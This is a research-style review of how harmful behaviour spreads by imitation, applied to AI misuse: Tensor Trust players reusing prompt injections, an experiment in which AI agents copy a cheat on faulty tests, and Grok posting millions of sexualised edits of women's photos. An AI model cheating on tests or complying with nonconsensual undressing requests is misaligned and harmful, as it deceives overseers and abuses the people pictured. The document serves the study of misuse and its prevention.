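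Just as stories of coping may discourage suicide, an AI system's public refusals might discourage misuse, especially if other users object to the request. None of these studies tested that. The comparison is also loose, because stories of coping help people who are suffering, whereas a refusal only obstructs someone who wants to harm somebody else.

### Mass shootings and the self-exciting model

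Phillips started from publicity and looked for deaths. Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2015), in *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings*, didn't measure publicity at all. They asked whether killings in the United States come in clusters, as they should if each one makes another more likely for a while. In their self-exciting model, the number of killings to expect on a given day is:

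expected killings = baseline + N × (sum of the influence left over from earlier killings)

The baseline is a running average, which follows slow changes such as a rise over several years. N is the average number of further killings that one killing incites. The influence fades exponentially, so the share of it that falls on day d after a killing is:

e^(−(d−1)/T) − e^(−d/T)

T is the average number of days the influence lasts. Towers and colleagues chose the values of N and T that made the actual dates most probable, then tested whether the model fitted significantly better than the baseline alone.

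| Events | Number | N (95% interval) | T in days (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass killings with firearms (four or more killed) | 176 | 0.30 (0.12 to 0.56) | 13.2 (4.3 to 46.8) |
| Mass killings without firearms | 56 | 0.23 (0.04 to 0.64) | 11.9 (3.2 to 89.5) |
| School shootings | 188 | 0.22 (0.10 to 0.42) | 12.9 (5.4 to 53.3) |
| Mass shootings with at most three killed | 373 | 0.28 (0.00 to 0.62) | 38 (0 to 90) |

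With N at 0.30 and T at 13.2, about 7% of a killing's influence falls on the next day, which adds roughly 0.02 expected killings to the daily average of 0.06. About 63% of the influence has passed after 13 days and 90% after a month. The incited killings can incite others, but the chain dies out because N is below 1. On average, each killing leads to about 0.43 further killings in all (0.30 + 0.30² + 0.30³ + …).

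The intervals are wide, so one mass killing with firearms may incite, on average, anywhere from about one-eighth of a new killing to more than half of one. Towers and colleagues found no significant contagion for shootings with at most three deaths, and suggested that these are too common to cause a sensation. But their estimate for those shootings, 0.28, is nearly the same as for mass killings, and the data were too noisy to distinguish it from zero. The result is therefore only weak evidence that smaller shootings aren't contagious.

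Lankford and Tomek (2017) analysed the same 232 mass killings and found no significant contagion. They compared the number of killings that came within 14 days of the previous one with the number expected from random timing. Towers, Mubayi and Castillo-Chavez (2018), in *Detecting the contagion effect in mass killings*, replied that this test could hardly have found an effect. Random timing predicts that 69% of killings will fall within 14 days of the last one, and the contagion model predicts 71%. The two models differ mainly in the first few days, when contagion produces extra killings, so a 14-day window hides most of that difference.

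The observed share was 71%, which was compatible with either model because there were so few killings. When Towers and colleagues compared the models day by day, the contagion model fitted better. It also did better on 102 later killings that neither team had used.

The reply is convincing about the weakness of the two-week test, but less so about contagion. Towers and colleagues were defending their own result. They compared a contagion model that used a running average with a random model that assumed a constant rate, so the running average may explain some of the better fit. Their original test in 2015 didn't have this problem, because both models used the same baseline. Clustering doesn't prove imitation, because anything that makes killings more likely across the country for a week or two would produce the same pattern. The model also can't show whether a killer would otherwise have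 acted a month later, or whether he had heard of the previous case.

Killings close together in time weren't especially close together geographically, which is some evidence that they spread through national news rather than local word of mouth. A reply in a public AI thread usually has a far smaller audience than national news, so a single exposure might have much less effect.

Boyd and Molyneux (2021), in *Assessing the contagiousness of mass shootings with nonparametric Hawkes processes*, also distinguish between coverage that incites someone to act and coverage that teaches them how earlier killers did it. Researchers can't tell the two apart from the dates of killings. For AI misuse, they could at least compare the wording of requests to see whether a technique had passed from one user to another.

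### Hyundai and Kia thefts after instructional videos

Car theft is more like a misuse technique, because people posted videos teaching others how to do it. Many older Hyundai and Kia cars in the United States lacked an electronic immobiliser, a device that stops the engine from starting without the right key. According to the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025), immobilisers were standard on 26% of the two companies' 2015 models, compared with 96% for other manufacturers. The institute, which analyses insurance records, matched about 6.5 million cars eligible for a later software fix.

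Before 2020, owners of Hyundai and Kia cars filed theft claims at close to the national rate. By the second half of 2023 they filed 11.7 claims per 1,000 cars insured for a year. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* puts this at more than 11 times the rate in early 2020 and more than eight times the rate for other brands. CBT News reported that theft losses in Wisconsin rose to over 30 times their 2019 level after the cars attracted attention on social media in 2021.

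Grok is hard to interpret because a larger audience and an easier tool arrived together. The car thefts help with this problem because the older cars had been just as easy to steal in 2018, so greater ease can't explain the rise. A general crime wave can't explain it either, because claims for all manufacturers combined stayed fairly level. The main change seems to have been that more people knew about the weakness and had seen others exploit it.

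It is less certain how much of the rise came from public videos, and the Highway Loss Data Institute attributes it only partly to them. Claims began to climb in mid-2020, before the attention in Wisconsin, so some of the first thieves may have learned from friends. Insurance records don't show what a thief had watched, or whether he stole because he had learned the technique or because he wanted attention for a video of his own. But thefts stayed high for years, so the videos can't merely have brought forward thefts that would have happened a few weeks later.

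Removing the videos was difficult because people moved them between platforms. In a 2023 article on these thefts, Fortune quoted the digital forensics expert Hany Farid, who called it "a Whack-A-Mole problem". TikTok said its software could recognise nudity more easily than it could recognise teenagers breaking into cars.

Hyundai and Kia began offering the software fix in February 2023. Cars that received it had 46% fewer theft claims than eligible cars that hadn't, and 52% fewer claims for theft of the whole vehicle, after the institute adjusted for factors including model, state, month and the driver's age. Owners chose whether to get the fix, so the two groups may have differed in ways the records don't capture. Those who got it might have parked in safer places, or they might have lived in areas with more theft.

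Vandalism claims were 50% higher for the fixed cars, probably because thieves broke in and then couldn't start the engine. A count of completed thefts would have missed these attempts, just as a count of AI outputs misses the requests that a system refused.

The fix accounts for only part of the later decline. By December 2024, claims for eligible cars had fallen by about 70% from their peak in mid-2023, but only about 40% of those cars had received the fix. The fix reduces claims by 46%, so applying it to 40% of the cars would lower the total by about 18%. Even 73% uptake, Hyundai's highest in any state among cars still insured, would lower it by only 34%. Claims for unfixed cars also fell. The institute suggests that awareness of the fix put thieves off these brands altogether, in which case comparing fixed with unfixed cars understates its effect. The trend may also have become less popular.

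Car theft was also falling overall. Insurance Journal's *Hyundai, Kia’s Anti-Theft Measures Fuel Steep Dip in US Vehicle Thefts* (2025) reported that all vehicle thefts fell by 16.6% in 2024, to 850,708, and named better supplies of spare parts as another reason. Carrier Management (2026) gives the Hyundai and Kia share of thefts as 21% in 2023, 16% in 2024 and 14% in 2025. These figures imply that thefts of the two brands fell by about 36% in 2024, from roughly 214,000 to 136,000, while thefts of all other vehicles fell by about 11%. Most of the decline for Hyundai and Kia was therefore specific to those brands.

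AI misuse could spread faster than these thefts did. A thief has to find a suitable car and risk arrest, whereas someone who sees a technique in a public thread can try it within seconds. Millions of people can also use the same vulnerable system at once. Rumours of a fix would deter fewer people, because checking whether a technique still works takes almost no effort.

A company that runs its own AI system can patch it for every user at once. Hyundai and Kia had to wait for owners to bring in their cars for an anti-theft fix, and most of the eligible cars still lacked it after nearly two years. The developer of an open-weight model is in a worse position than the carmakers because, unlike a car owner, someone who misuses a model on his own machine has no reason to install a fix.

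## Experiments on what people copy when they can see others act

Unlike researchers who work from death records or insurance claims, experimenters can control who sees other people's behaviour. But they mostly have to study milder behaviour, such as downloading a song or dropping a flyer, because they can't reasonably spread serious abuse to see who copies it.

### Songs with and without download counts

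Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 people, mostly young Americans, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. The site assigned each visitor at random to one of nine "worlds". In one world, visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. In the other eight, they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. These eight worlds all started with download counts of zero and developed separately.

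The first time the team ran the experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. The second time, visitors who could see the download counts got a list with the most downloaded song at the top.

In both runs, download counts made the popular songs more popular and the unpopular ones less so. The team measured this inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song has the same share of downloads and close to 1 if a single song has nearly all of them. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) reports coefficients of 0.28 to 0.42 for the eight worlds with the grid and 0.45 to 0.56 for those with the ranked list. Visitors had about a 20% chance of listening to the most popular song in the grid, and almost a 50% chance when it was at the top of a list. The position itself may explain some of that increase,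 since people tend to click on whatever comes first.

The counts also made success harder to predict. Salganik and colleagues measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's share of downloads between two worlds. If a song gets 5% of the downloads in one world and 2% in each of two others, the differences are 3, 3 and 0 points, and the average is 2. By this measure, worlds with counts differed from each other more than random halves of the world without counts did. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. In a follow-up with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray*, the experimenters inverted the popularity ranking, and for most songs the false popularity became real over time.

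If people choose AI requests in a similar way, users of a public surface will concentrate on a few kinds of request, and which ones will depend partly on luck. A trend for one type of abusive edit doesn't necessarily mean that users strongly wanted it beforehand.

But the download counts had little effect on the total number of downloads. In the first run, visitors downloaded an average of 1.2 songs each with counts and 1.1 without, and in the second run 1.4 and 1.5. When Salganik and Watts repeated the experiment with 2,930 older participants, the averages were 1.4 with counts and 1.2 without. Seeing other people's choices mainly changed which songs people picked. However, everyone had come to the site to hear music, so the experiment couldn't show whether a visible crowd attracts people who weren't interested before, which is the more worrying possibility for AI misuse.

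### Invitations from several people

In *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, Centola (2010) tested the idea of complex contagion with 1,528 people from health websites. He gave each participant six or eight anonymous "health buddies". Whenever a buddy joined a new health forum, the participant got an email inviting them to join too. Nobody outside the study knew of the forum, so advertising and news coverage could not affect the result.

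Centola randomly assigned people to two types of network. In the clustered type, a person's buddies tended to be each other's buddies, so several invitations could come from the same circle. In the other, he assigned ties at random. Across six pairs of networks, an average of 54% of people joined the forum in the clustered networks and 38% in the random ones, and it spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks. People were significantly more likely to join after a second invitation than after only one. A third raised the likelihood again, by somewhat less, and further invitations had no detectable effect, perhaps because few people received that many.

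People who received more invitations were also more likely to keep using the forum. Fewer than 15% of those who joined after one invitation ever came back, compared with more than 30% after two and 40% after three. But Centola didn't assign the number of invitations at random, so this difference is weaker evidence than the comparison of networks.

Each extra invitation came from a different buddy, so the experiment can't show whether invitations from several people have more influence than the same number from one person.

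### Visible rule-breaking

A descriptive norm is a person's belief about what others do, as distinct from what others approve of. The two can conflict, as when graffiti covers an alley wall beneath a sign forbidding it. In *The Spreading of Disorder*, Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg (2008) staged six such conflicts in public places. In each, they made it look as if people had either kept or broken one rule, then watched from out of sight to see whether passers-by broke another.

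| Sign of a broken rule | What the researchers counted | Share when the first rule seemed kept | Share when it seemed broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graffiti in an alley | Littering a flyer | 33% | 69% |
| Bicycles locked to a fence despite a police sign | Using a forbidden gap in the fence | 27% | 82% |
| Shopping trolleys left in a car park | Littering a flyer | 30% | 58% |
| The sound of illegal fireworks | Littering a flyer | 52% | 80% |
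| Graffiti on a mailbox | Stealing an envelope with €5 in it | 13% | 27% |
| Litter around a mailbox | Stealing an envelope with €5 in it | 13% | 25% |

Passers-by broke a different rule from the one they had seen broken, so they weren't copying a technique. Keizer and colleagues suggest that seeing one broken rule weakens people's general wish to behave properly, so they act out of laziness or greed instead. If this also happens online, a thread of sexualised edits might make readers more willing to misuse AI in other ways. Researchers who only looked for copies of the original request would miss this effect.

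The effects look very large, but the groups were small, with 44 to 77 people or parties in each. The two theft results are the least reliable. Both use the same comparison group of 71 people, about nine of whom took the envelope, so a few unusually honest passers-by in that group could have inflated both effects. For the theft result with litter around the mailbox, the published test statistic also gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.06, slightly above the conventional 0.05 threshold.

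Lanfear (2017) reports in *Disorder in the Neighborhood* that researchers in several other European countries have since replicated the study. In the largest test, *Revisiting Broken Windows*, Volker (2017) ran 84 field experiments with 12,528 people in 33 neighbourhoods. She found that signs of disorder had a smaller effect than the original work suggested, and that the effect depended on the neighbourhood and the person.

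Keuschnigg and Wolbring (2015) ran three field experiments in Munich and found that disorder made people more likely to take an envelope containing €5, but not one containing €100. They concluded that disorder encourages only fairly harmless violations. Research announced by Northeastern University (2019) also found little evidence that disorder in a neighbourhood causes crime, although that is a different question from how a passer-by reacts on the spot.

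It isn't clear which envelope AI misuse resembles. Typing a request takes as little effort as dropping a flyer, and some users may see it as a joke. Others will realise that the request could seriously hurt the person in the photo, or will worry about their own reputation. Other people's bad behaviour may have little influence on these users.

### Trolling and posted rules

*Anyone Can Become a Troll* (Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which people took part in a simulated online discussion. They were more likely to post trolling comments if they were in a bad mood or had seen other people's trolling, and the two together doubled the probability. The researchers also analysed comments on a large news site over time and found that mood and the surrounding discussion explained trolling better than a person's own history of trolling.

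This is evidence that seeing others behave badly can lead more people to do so, rather than merely bringing together a fixed minority who already do. But the experiment only concerns people's willingness to do harm, since everyone already knows how to write an insult. On a public AI surface, a single post could affect both people's willingness to do harm and their ability to do it.

Visible norms can also restrain people. Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups* describes an experiment on r/science, a Reddit forum with 13 million subscribers, which the researcher J. Nathan Matias reported in a 2019 paper. The experiment covered 2,190 discussions over a month in 2016. Some of them, chosen at random, had a message at the top listing the kinds of comment that moderators would remove. The message raised a first-time commenter's chance of following the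 rules by about eight percentage points, from 52.5%.

The message also raised newcomers' participation by 70% on average, according to the paper's abstract, which NEWS.am reproduced. The total number of violations could therefore have risen even though a larger share of newcomers followed the rules. Suppose 100 newcomers would have commented without the message, and about 48 of them would have broken the rules. If 170 commented with the message and 61% complied, about 66 would have broken them. The averages may not combine this simply, but the example shows why it matters whether researchers report the share of bad behaviour or the amount.

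The message also mentioned the forum's 1,200 moderators, so some newcomers may have complied because they expected someone to enforce the rules. A company could display similar rules in a private chat, but it couldn't easily show other users respecting them. In *The Importance of Demonstratively Restoring Order*, Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg (2013) found that people followed norms most when they saw signs of others correcting a violation, even more than when everything was in order. By analogy, seeing users object to an abusive request might discourage misuse more than seeing a thread with no such request, though nobody in these experiments was using AI.

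### Tensor Trust: reading an attack and using it

The closest evidence on AI misuse comes from *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026). The study is a matched observational comparison, not an experiment, because nobody randomly assigned which attack each person saw.

One study examined Tensor Trust, an online game that researchers released in 2023. Each player had a virtual bank account and wrote instructions for a language model that guarded it. The model was supposed to reply "access granted" only to someone with the right code. Other players tried to get in with a prompt injection, an input that leads a model to ignore its instructions. If they succeeded, they took 5% or 10% of the balance.

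Players could open a history of the attacks on their own account, with the full text of each attack, the model's reply and any money lost. They couldn't read attacks on anyone else, because the game's public feed listed only account names and sums.

The data contain 563,349 records from June 2023 to February 2024. Of these, 415,644 are attacks on other players, and 7.9% of those attacks succeeded. In the rest, players were testing texts on their own defences or in a practice area. Each time a player first received a particular text from someone else, Chen and colleagues made this comparison:

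1. They drew up to five other texts that players had sent to similar accounts in the previous 24 hours. "Similar" meant that the accounts used the same language model and had a similar balance.
2. They left out any text that the player had already used or would receive within the next 14 days.
3. They checked which of the texts, received or not, the player used against someone else within a week.

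All these texts are compared for the same player at the same moment. Active players both send and receive more attacks, so comparing different players could make activity look like imitation.

| What happened to the text | Number of cases | Reused within a week |
|---|---|---|
| Received, and it broke the player's defence | 13,839 | 10.0% |
| Received, and the model revealed the access code | 7,164 | 7.4% |
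| Received, and it nearly worked | 9,621 | 1.0% |
| Received, and it failed | 215,205 | 0.72% |
| Sent to similar players but never received | about 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The gap between 10.0% and 0.03% is partly to be expected. The texts had at least 40 characters, so players who hadn't received a text were unlikely to use it unless they had found it elsewhere. Most of the texts they hadn't received had probably also failed, since most attacks did. But when Chen and colleagues compared the same text in both situations, players who had received it as a successful attack were still about nine or ten percentage points more likely to reuse it.

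Players used an attacker's other texts, which they had never received, no more often than the matched texts. If they had learned attacks by talking to the attacker or through a shared chat group, they should have picked up those other texts too. A shared chat group is therefore a less likely explanation, although an attacker might still have passed on one particular text.

Comparisons between received attacks are more informative, because players could read all of them. Players were 7.3 percentage points more likely to reuse an attack that had succeeded against them than one that had failed, holding the text, the defence and the attacker constant. Within the first two weeks, 81% of the reuse of successful attacks happened on the first day.

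Players seem to have cared whether the game counted an attack as a success, not whether the model's reply sounded like one. In the near-misses, the reply began with "access granted" but went on with other words, so the game counted the attack as a failure. A research assistant who didn't know the purpose of the study read 69% of a sample of these replies as granting access, and another 29% as partly granting it. Yet players reused the attacks that produced such replies about as rarely as they reused ordinary failures.

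Players who had received an attack that almost worked were about as likely to try a reworded version of it as players who had received a successful one. When interactions with an AI are public, readers may likewise ignore requests that the system refused but use ones that almost worked as a starting point.

### Copying by players who were already attacking

Reuse was heavily concentrated among active attackers. The table shows the difference in reuse between successful and failed attacks, by how many attacks the receiving player had made in the previous week.

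| Attacks on others in the previous week | Extra reuse after a successful attack |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4 points |
| 1 to 9 | 4.5 points |
| 10 to 49 | 8.2 points |
| 50 or more | 17.4 points |

Players were no more likely to attack someone in the week after a successful attack on them than after a failed one, but the text they chose differed. This resembles the Music Lab result, where seeing others' choices changed which songs people downloaded much more than how many they downloaded.

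The game could hardly test whether seeing attacks recruits new attackers. Of the 3,244 players who attacked others, only 77 had received an attack before making their first. The others started before they had anything to copy, presumably because they had joined in order to attack. Only six players used a text they had received in their first attack.

Copying may have made existing attackers more effective, even without new attackers. Of the attacks that Chen and colleagues could classify, 8.9% used texts that the attacker had received before first using them, but these attacks made up 23.2% of the successful ones. They worked 16.4% of the time, compared with 4.1% for attacks using texts that the attacker was the first to use. Some texts passed from victim to victim, in one case through seven players. These figures show only the order of events, so some players might have found the same texts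 even if they had not been attacked.

The attack history also helped players defend themselves, which was its main purpose. Chen and colleagues followed 12,531 break-ins and found that the owner returned within a week in only 27% of cases. Of those who returned, 78% changed their defence and 45% used the attack or a close variant against someone else, with many doing both.

The changes seem to have worked. After a player changed a defence, the success rate of attacks of the same kind against that player fell by 24.5 percentage points relative to other defenders over the same period (95% interval about 13 to 36). The estimate uses only 203 break-ins, because it requires attacks on both the player and other defenders before and after the change. The players involved were also more experienced than most. Showing victims the full text was therefore associated with both repaired defences and reused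 attacks, and anyone who publishes a flaw in an AI system faces the same conflict.

### From a game to real misuse

Tensor Trust players were allowed to attack each other and earned points for it. They didn't risk arrest, a ban or their friends' contempt, and the victims lost only virtual money. The 10% reuse rate is therefore a poor guide to what ordinary people would do after seeing a harmful request. It may be a better guide to what people who already trade jailbreaks would do, since they have also overcome most of the reluctance that the game removed.

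The audience also differed from that of a public thread on X. Players read attacks on their own accounts and had a practical reason to study the ones that had worked. On X, the person in the photo is unlikely to copy the request, so any copying would come from onlookers. There may be far more onlookers, but most will be less interested. Chen and colleagues also didn't know whether a player had opened a particular entry. Reuse was much more common when the player had been active in the hour before the attack arrived. This fits the idea that players had to see an attack to copy it, but active players were also the most likely to attack.

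The preference for attacks that worked seems more likely to carry over to real misuse. Tensor Trust players learned which attacks had succeeded, and everyone in a thread can learn much the same from a public bot's replies. But someone who finds a supposed jailbreak on a forum often has only the poster's claim that it works.

The speed of copying in Tensor Trust is harder to apply to AI misuse outside the game. If people copied a public technique as quickly as players did, a patch released after a week would come too late to prevent most of the first round of copying. But a player who repaired one account left all the others open to the same attack text, which a provider's patch wouldn't do.

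### AI agents that copy cheating

AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, can also copy misuse they see. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which agents got programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. The agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' work. In one experiment, adding a single cheat labelled "accepted" to the record raised the share of agents that cheated from 44% to 96% for one OpenAI model, and from 9% to 86% for an older one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In another test, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. Warnings from an honest agent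 worked much better than rejection, as long as the cheat wasn't already labelled "accepted" in the record. With one cheater's unlabelled work in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two.

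## Misuse in public view on Grok, Tay and Sora

Users of real public platforms aren't randomly assigned to see abusive requests, so researchers have to infer how misuse spreads from what users posted. The largest case so far is the wave of sexualised images that Grok posted on X around New Year 2026. Several groups counted the images while the wave was still going on. Its cause is much harder to identify, because a new editing tool, a change in which requests Grok would accept and a post by Elon Musk all came within a couple of weeks of each other.

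### From the first public replies to the New Year surge

Grok began replying publicly on X on 7 March 2025, according to Bobek and colleagues. Within two months, some users were asking it to undress women in photos. *Kenyans on X raise alarm after users use Grok AI chatbot* (Gachie, 2025) describes an early case. A woman had posted a photo of herself and asked people to edit out her sunglasses. A man asked Grok to remove some of her clothes as well, Grok complied, and he asked for more. Somebody captured the exchange and shared it on X, where many people condemned it. Anyone who shared it in disgust also showed their followers that the request worked.

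On the same day, 6 May, the news site 404 Media published Maiberg's (2025) *Elon Musk's Grok AI Will 'Remove Her Clothes' In Public, On X*, which reported similar requests after a tip from Kolina Koltai of the investigative group Bellingcat. Sometimes Grok replied with a link to a separate chat, so the request was public but the picture wasn't in the thread. Newcombe, in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is as Gross as You Might Expect*, put the number of users at "dozens" and noted that Grok refused to make anyone entirely nude. Fact-checkers at DUBAWA thought the requests were "becoming a norm" on X. One woman reported the post that had asked Grok to undress her, and X answered that the post didn't violate its policies.

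Grok began to refuse such requests after the May coverage, but the requests may not have stopped everywhere. In July 2025, TechCabal's *The men undressing women with X's Grok* described a growing number of users in Nigeria and other African countries who harassed women this way. One said he wasn't after nudity and only wanted to "flex my tech intelligence". He apologised after an employer saw a LinkedIn post about his behaviour and he almost lost a contract. Because the thread was public, he had an audience to impress but also risked his reputation.

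Reporters at The Quint, an Indian news site, searched X and traced the first successful request in the new wave to 17 December, from an account based in Canada. Requests increased on 27 December, when one user made them under several other people's posts, and by 30 December Grok had received hundreds. The search could only find posts that were still online, so there may have been earlier requests.

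Copyleaks' *Grok and the Rise of Nonconsensual Image Manipulation* (2025) gives a different origin. Copyleaks, which sells software for detecting AI images, says some adult-content creators asked Grok for sexualised pictures of themselves as marketing, and other users almost immediately made similar requests about women who hadn't agreed. The two accounts are compatible. If Copyleaks is right, many people first saw consensual examples and then copied the requests without the consent of the women pictured.

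Around the same time, X added a tool for editing other people's pictures. Ynet's *Grok can put a bikini on anything* explains that users could open the tool with a single click on an image and edit it without getting the owner's consent or notifying anyone. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on it.

*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), found that Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January. The daily average rose roughly fourteenfold, from about 35,000 to about 490,000. On 8 January, X restricted image requests to paying users, and the number of images fell.

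### Four estimates of the sexualised share

Those totals include every kind of image. Four estimates of the sexualised share range from 41% to 85%. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find women in the images and another to judge whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by eye. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online hate, drew a random sample. Bouchaud (2026) produced an estimate for the European non-profit AI Forensics in *Grok Unleashed*. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, watched Grok's output for 24 hours, as Bloomberg reported in *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

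| Who | Images examined | Dates | What they counted | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women, men or children | 65% |
| Bouchaud | 20,000 | 25 December to 1 January | Anyone in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini | 53% |
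| Genevieve Oh | One day's output | 5 to 6 January | Sexually suggestive or undressing images | 85% of Grok's images overall |

Much of the disagreement comes from definitions. In Bouchaud's sample, 53% of the images showed people in minimal attire, and 81% of those people appeared to be women, so women in minimal attire made up about 43% of all the images. That is close to the 41% Conger and colleagues found, although the two samples overlap by only one day. The Center for Countering Digital Hate also counted men and children, and treated any picture of a person in swimwear as sexualised, which would include joke pictures of politicians in bikinis.

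The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the Center's calculation. The Center classed 12,995 of the 20,000 images (65%) as sexualised and scaled that share up to the 4.6 million images Grok posted in the period, which gives about three million. With a random sample of this size, chance alone would move the 65% by less than one percentage point either way. The estimate for children is less certain because it rests on 101 images, which scale up to about 23,000. Chance alone would allow anything from about 19,000 to 28,000, and neither software nor people can reliably tell a person's age from an altered picture.

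Oh counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. The Star's *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X*, which carries the full Bloomberg article, adds that the other five leading websites for such pictures averaged 79 an hour. Oh's count is probably too low. It comes to about 161,000 sexualised images a day. If those were 85% of the images Grok posted that day, the total was about 189,000, whereas the Times count implies an average of about 490,000 a day. Oh may have picked an unusually quiet day during the surge, but it seems likelier that her collection missed many images.

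The comparison with the other websites covers only published pictures. It shows that X had become by far the busiest public place for them, but it is weak evidence of how many people were making them in private.

None of the four groups could check whether the people in the pictures had consented. Fontana and colleagues tried to address this in their later sample from February and March 2026, when about 3% of Grok's image conversations were abusive. In 57 of 1,526 cases, the requester wrote as if the photo showed themselves. If the share was similar in early January, excluding such cases would hardly change the totals. The share may have been higher in the last days of December, though, if adult-content creators did start the trend.

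Aaj News' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos* (2026), which carries the Reuters text, gives the outcomes of the 102 requests that Reuters counted in ten minutes on 2 January. Grok fully complied with at least 21 and partly complied with seven more, or one picture for every three to four requests.

Most of the requests in the Reuters tally disappeared from X within 90 minutes, but Bouchaud found most of Grok's output still online on 2 January. Both could be true if users deleted their requests while Grok's replies stayed up. Later visitors would then have seen the pictures without the wording that produced them, so the technique would have been visible for much less time than the output.

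### Signs that users copied one another

The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a British non-profit that investigates online abuse, collected requests to Grok during a single hour on 7 January. CIR's *Grok'd* reports that 72% of the 1,625 requests it analysed concerned images of women, and 98% of these were sexualised. More than half of all the requests used similar or repeated language, and dozens were nearly identical, as if users had copied and pasted them.

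A technique spreading through public threads could produce this result, but so could the way CIR collected the requests. CIR searched by keyword, because X limits what outsiders can collect, and keyword searches return posts that resemble each other. The search also caught only part of the traffic. The Times figures imply more than 8,000 sexualised images of women in an average hour, about five times as many as all the requests CIR collected. The search would have been most likely to miss requests with unusual wording.

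The request is also so simple that a thousand people who wanted the same edit would write much the same short sentence, even if they had never seen anyone ask for it. Repetition is better evidence of copying when the wording is long or odd, such as when two strangers make the same spelling mistake. xAI could test for copying more reliably by comparing public requests with requests for the same edits in Grok's private app. If the private requests were just as similar to each other, the public threads couldn't be the reason.

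Some of the repetition must come from people reusing their own wording. CIR noticed that a few prolific accounts produced a substantial part of the abuse. Fontana and colleagues traced their 1,526 cases from February and March to 839 users. The 170 users who made more than one such request accounted for 56% of the cases, and the nine most active for 20%. The concentration may have been lower in January, when far more casual users were taking part, but any dataset with a few very busy accounts will contain a lot of repeated wording.

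Individual threads show more clearly how misuse spreads. The Star describes a 23-year-old student who had posted a picture of herself with her boyfriend in a bar. One stranger asked Grok to remove the boyfriend and put her in a bikini. A second, working from the first man's result, asked for something still more revealing. Bouchaud found teenagers who had asked Grok for harmless edits of their own photos, unknowingly showing other users that it would edit them. Others then asked for abusive edits in the comments.

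Even here, several people may have targeted the same photo because X showed it to all of them, or because they already disliked the person in it. Shalizi and Thomas described this problem, and a thread does not solve it, because the order of the posts shows only that the later users could have seen the earlier requests.

Public objections on X sometimes encouraged more misuse, although the experiments on litter and graffiti gave some reason to hope they would discourage it. When the musician in Rio de Janeiro protested publicly about her altered pictures, "a flood of copycats" asked for more explicit ones, according to Aaj News. An influencer told Bloomberg that the posts about her got worse after she defended herself. Some of those users may have been punishing the women for complaining rather than imitating others. Whatever their motives were, the protests brought new people to the photos.

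Users coaching each other is the most direct evidence that a technique passed from one person to another. The Quint found users on Reddit and Discord sharing requests that had worked and discussing how to change them once Grok began to refuse. It also describes screenshots of successful requests circulating on X until "curiosity turned into imitation". That is a reporter's judgement rather than a measurement, but it fits the behaviour of Tensor Trust players, who mostly reused attacks they knew had succeeded.

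### The other causes that arrived in the same weeks

Grok's replies had been public since March 2025. Reporters wrote about undressing requests in May, and anyone could see the pictures, yet the reports from those months describe dozens of users. The surge did not come until the end of December, more than half a year later, so visibility alone was not enough to set it off, and something else must have changed.

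One possible explanation for the fourteenfold rise is that Grok became more willing to comply. Fortune (2026) reported that in late December it "apparently began granting a large number of user requests" to alter images posted by others. On 2 January, Grok complied at least partly with about 27% of the requests Reuters saw. If greater compliance alone caused the rise, the earlier rate would have been around 2%. That is possible given the refusals that began in May, but it would mean a very strict system became lax almost overnight. The number of requests probably rose steeply as well.

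The editing tool is another possible cause. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) attributed the mass undressing to the new feature, and *The internet is calling out Grok for “nudifying” photos* (Digital Camera World, 2026) credited it with starting the bikini trend. The tool saved effort, and every user could see from it that X now considered it normal to edit strangers' pictures. But Grok averaged only about 35,000 images a day from 22 to 30 December, the nine days before Musk's posts, even though the tool was available for at least some of those days.

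The timing doesn't prove that Musk's endorsement caused the surge, though the Times writes that interest "exploded" on the day he posted. Hundreds of requests had already appeared by 30 December, and a trend that doubles every day grows fourteenfold in just under four days. A trend that spread entirely from user to user could therefore have produced a similar jump at about the same time, with Musk joining in shortly before it became huge. PetaPixel's *Sickening Photo Trend on X Sees Women’s Clothing Being Removed by Grok* (2026) says the trend began with pictures of famous people, including Musk. Most likely, his post reached a great many people at once, and some of them then set an example for others. Daily totals can't separate the two effects, since a user on the third day may have been copying Musk or a friend who had copied Musk.

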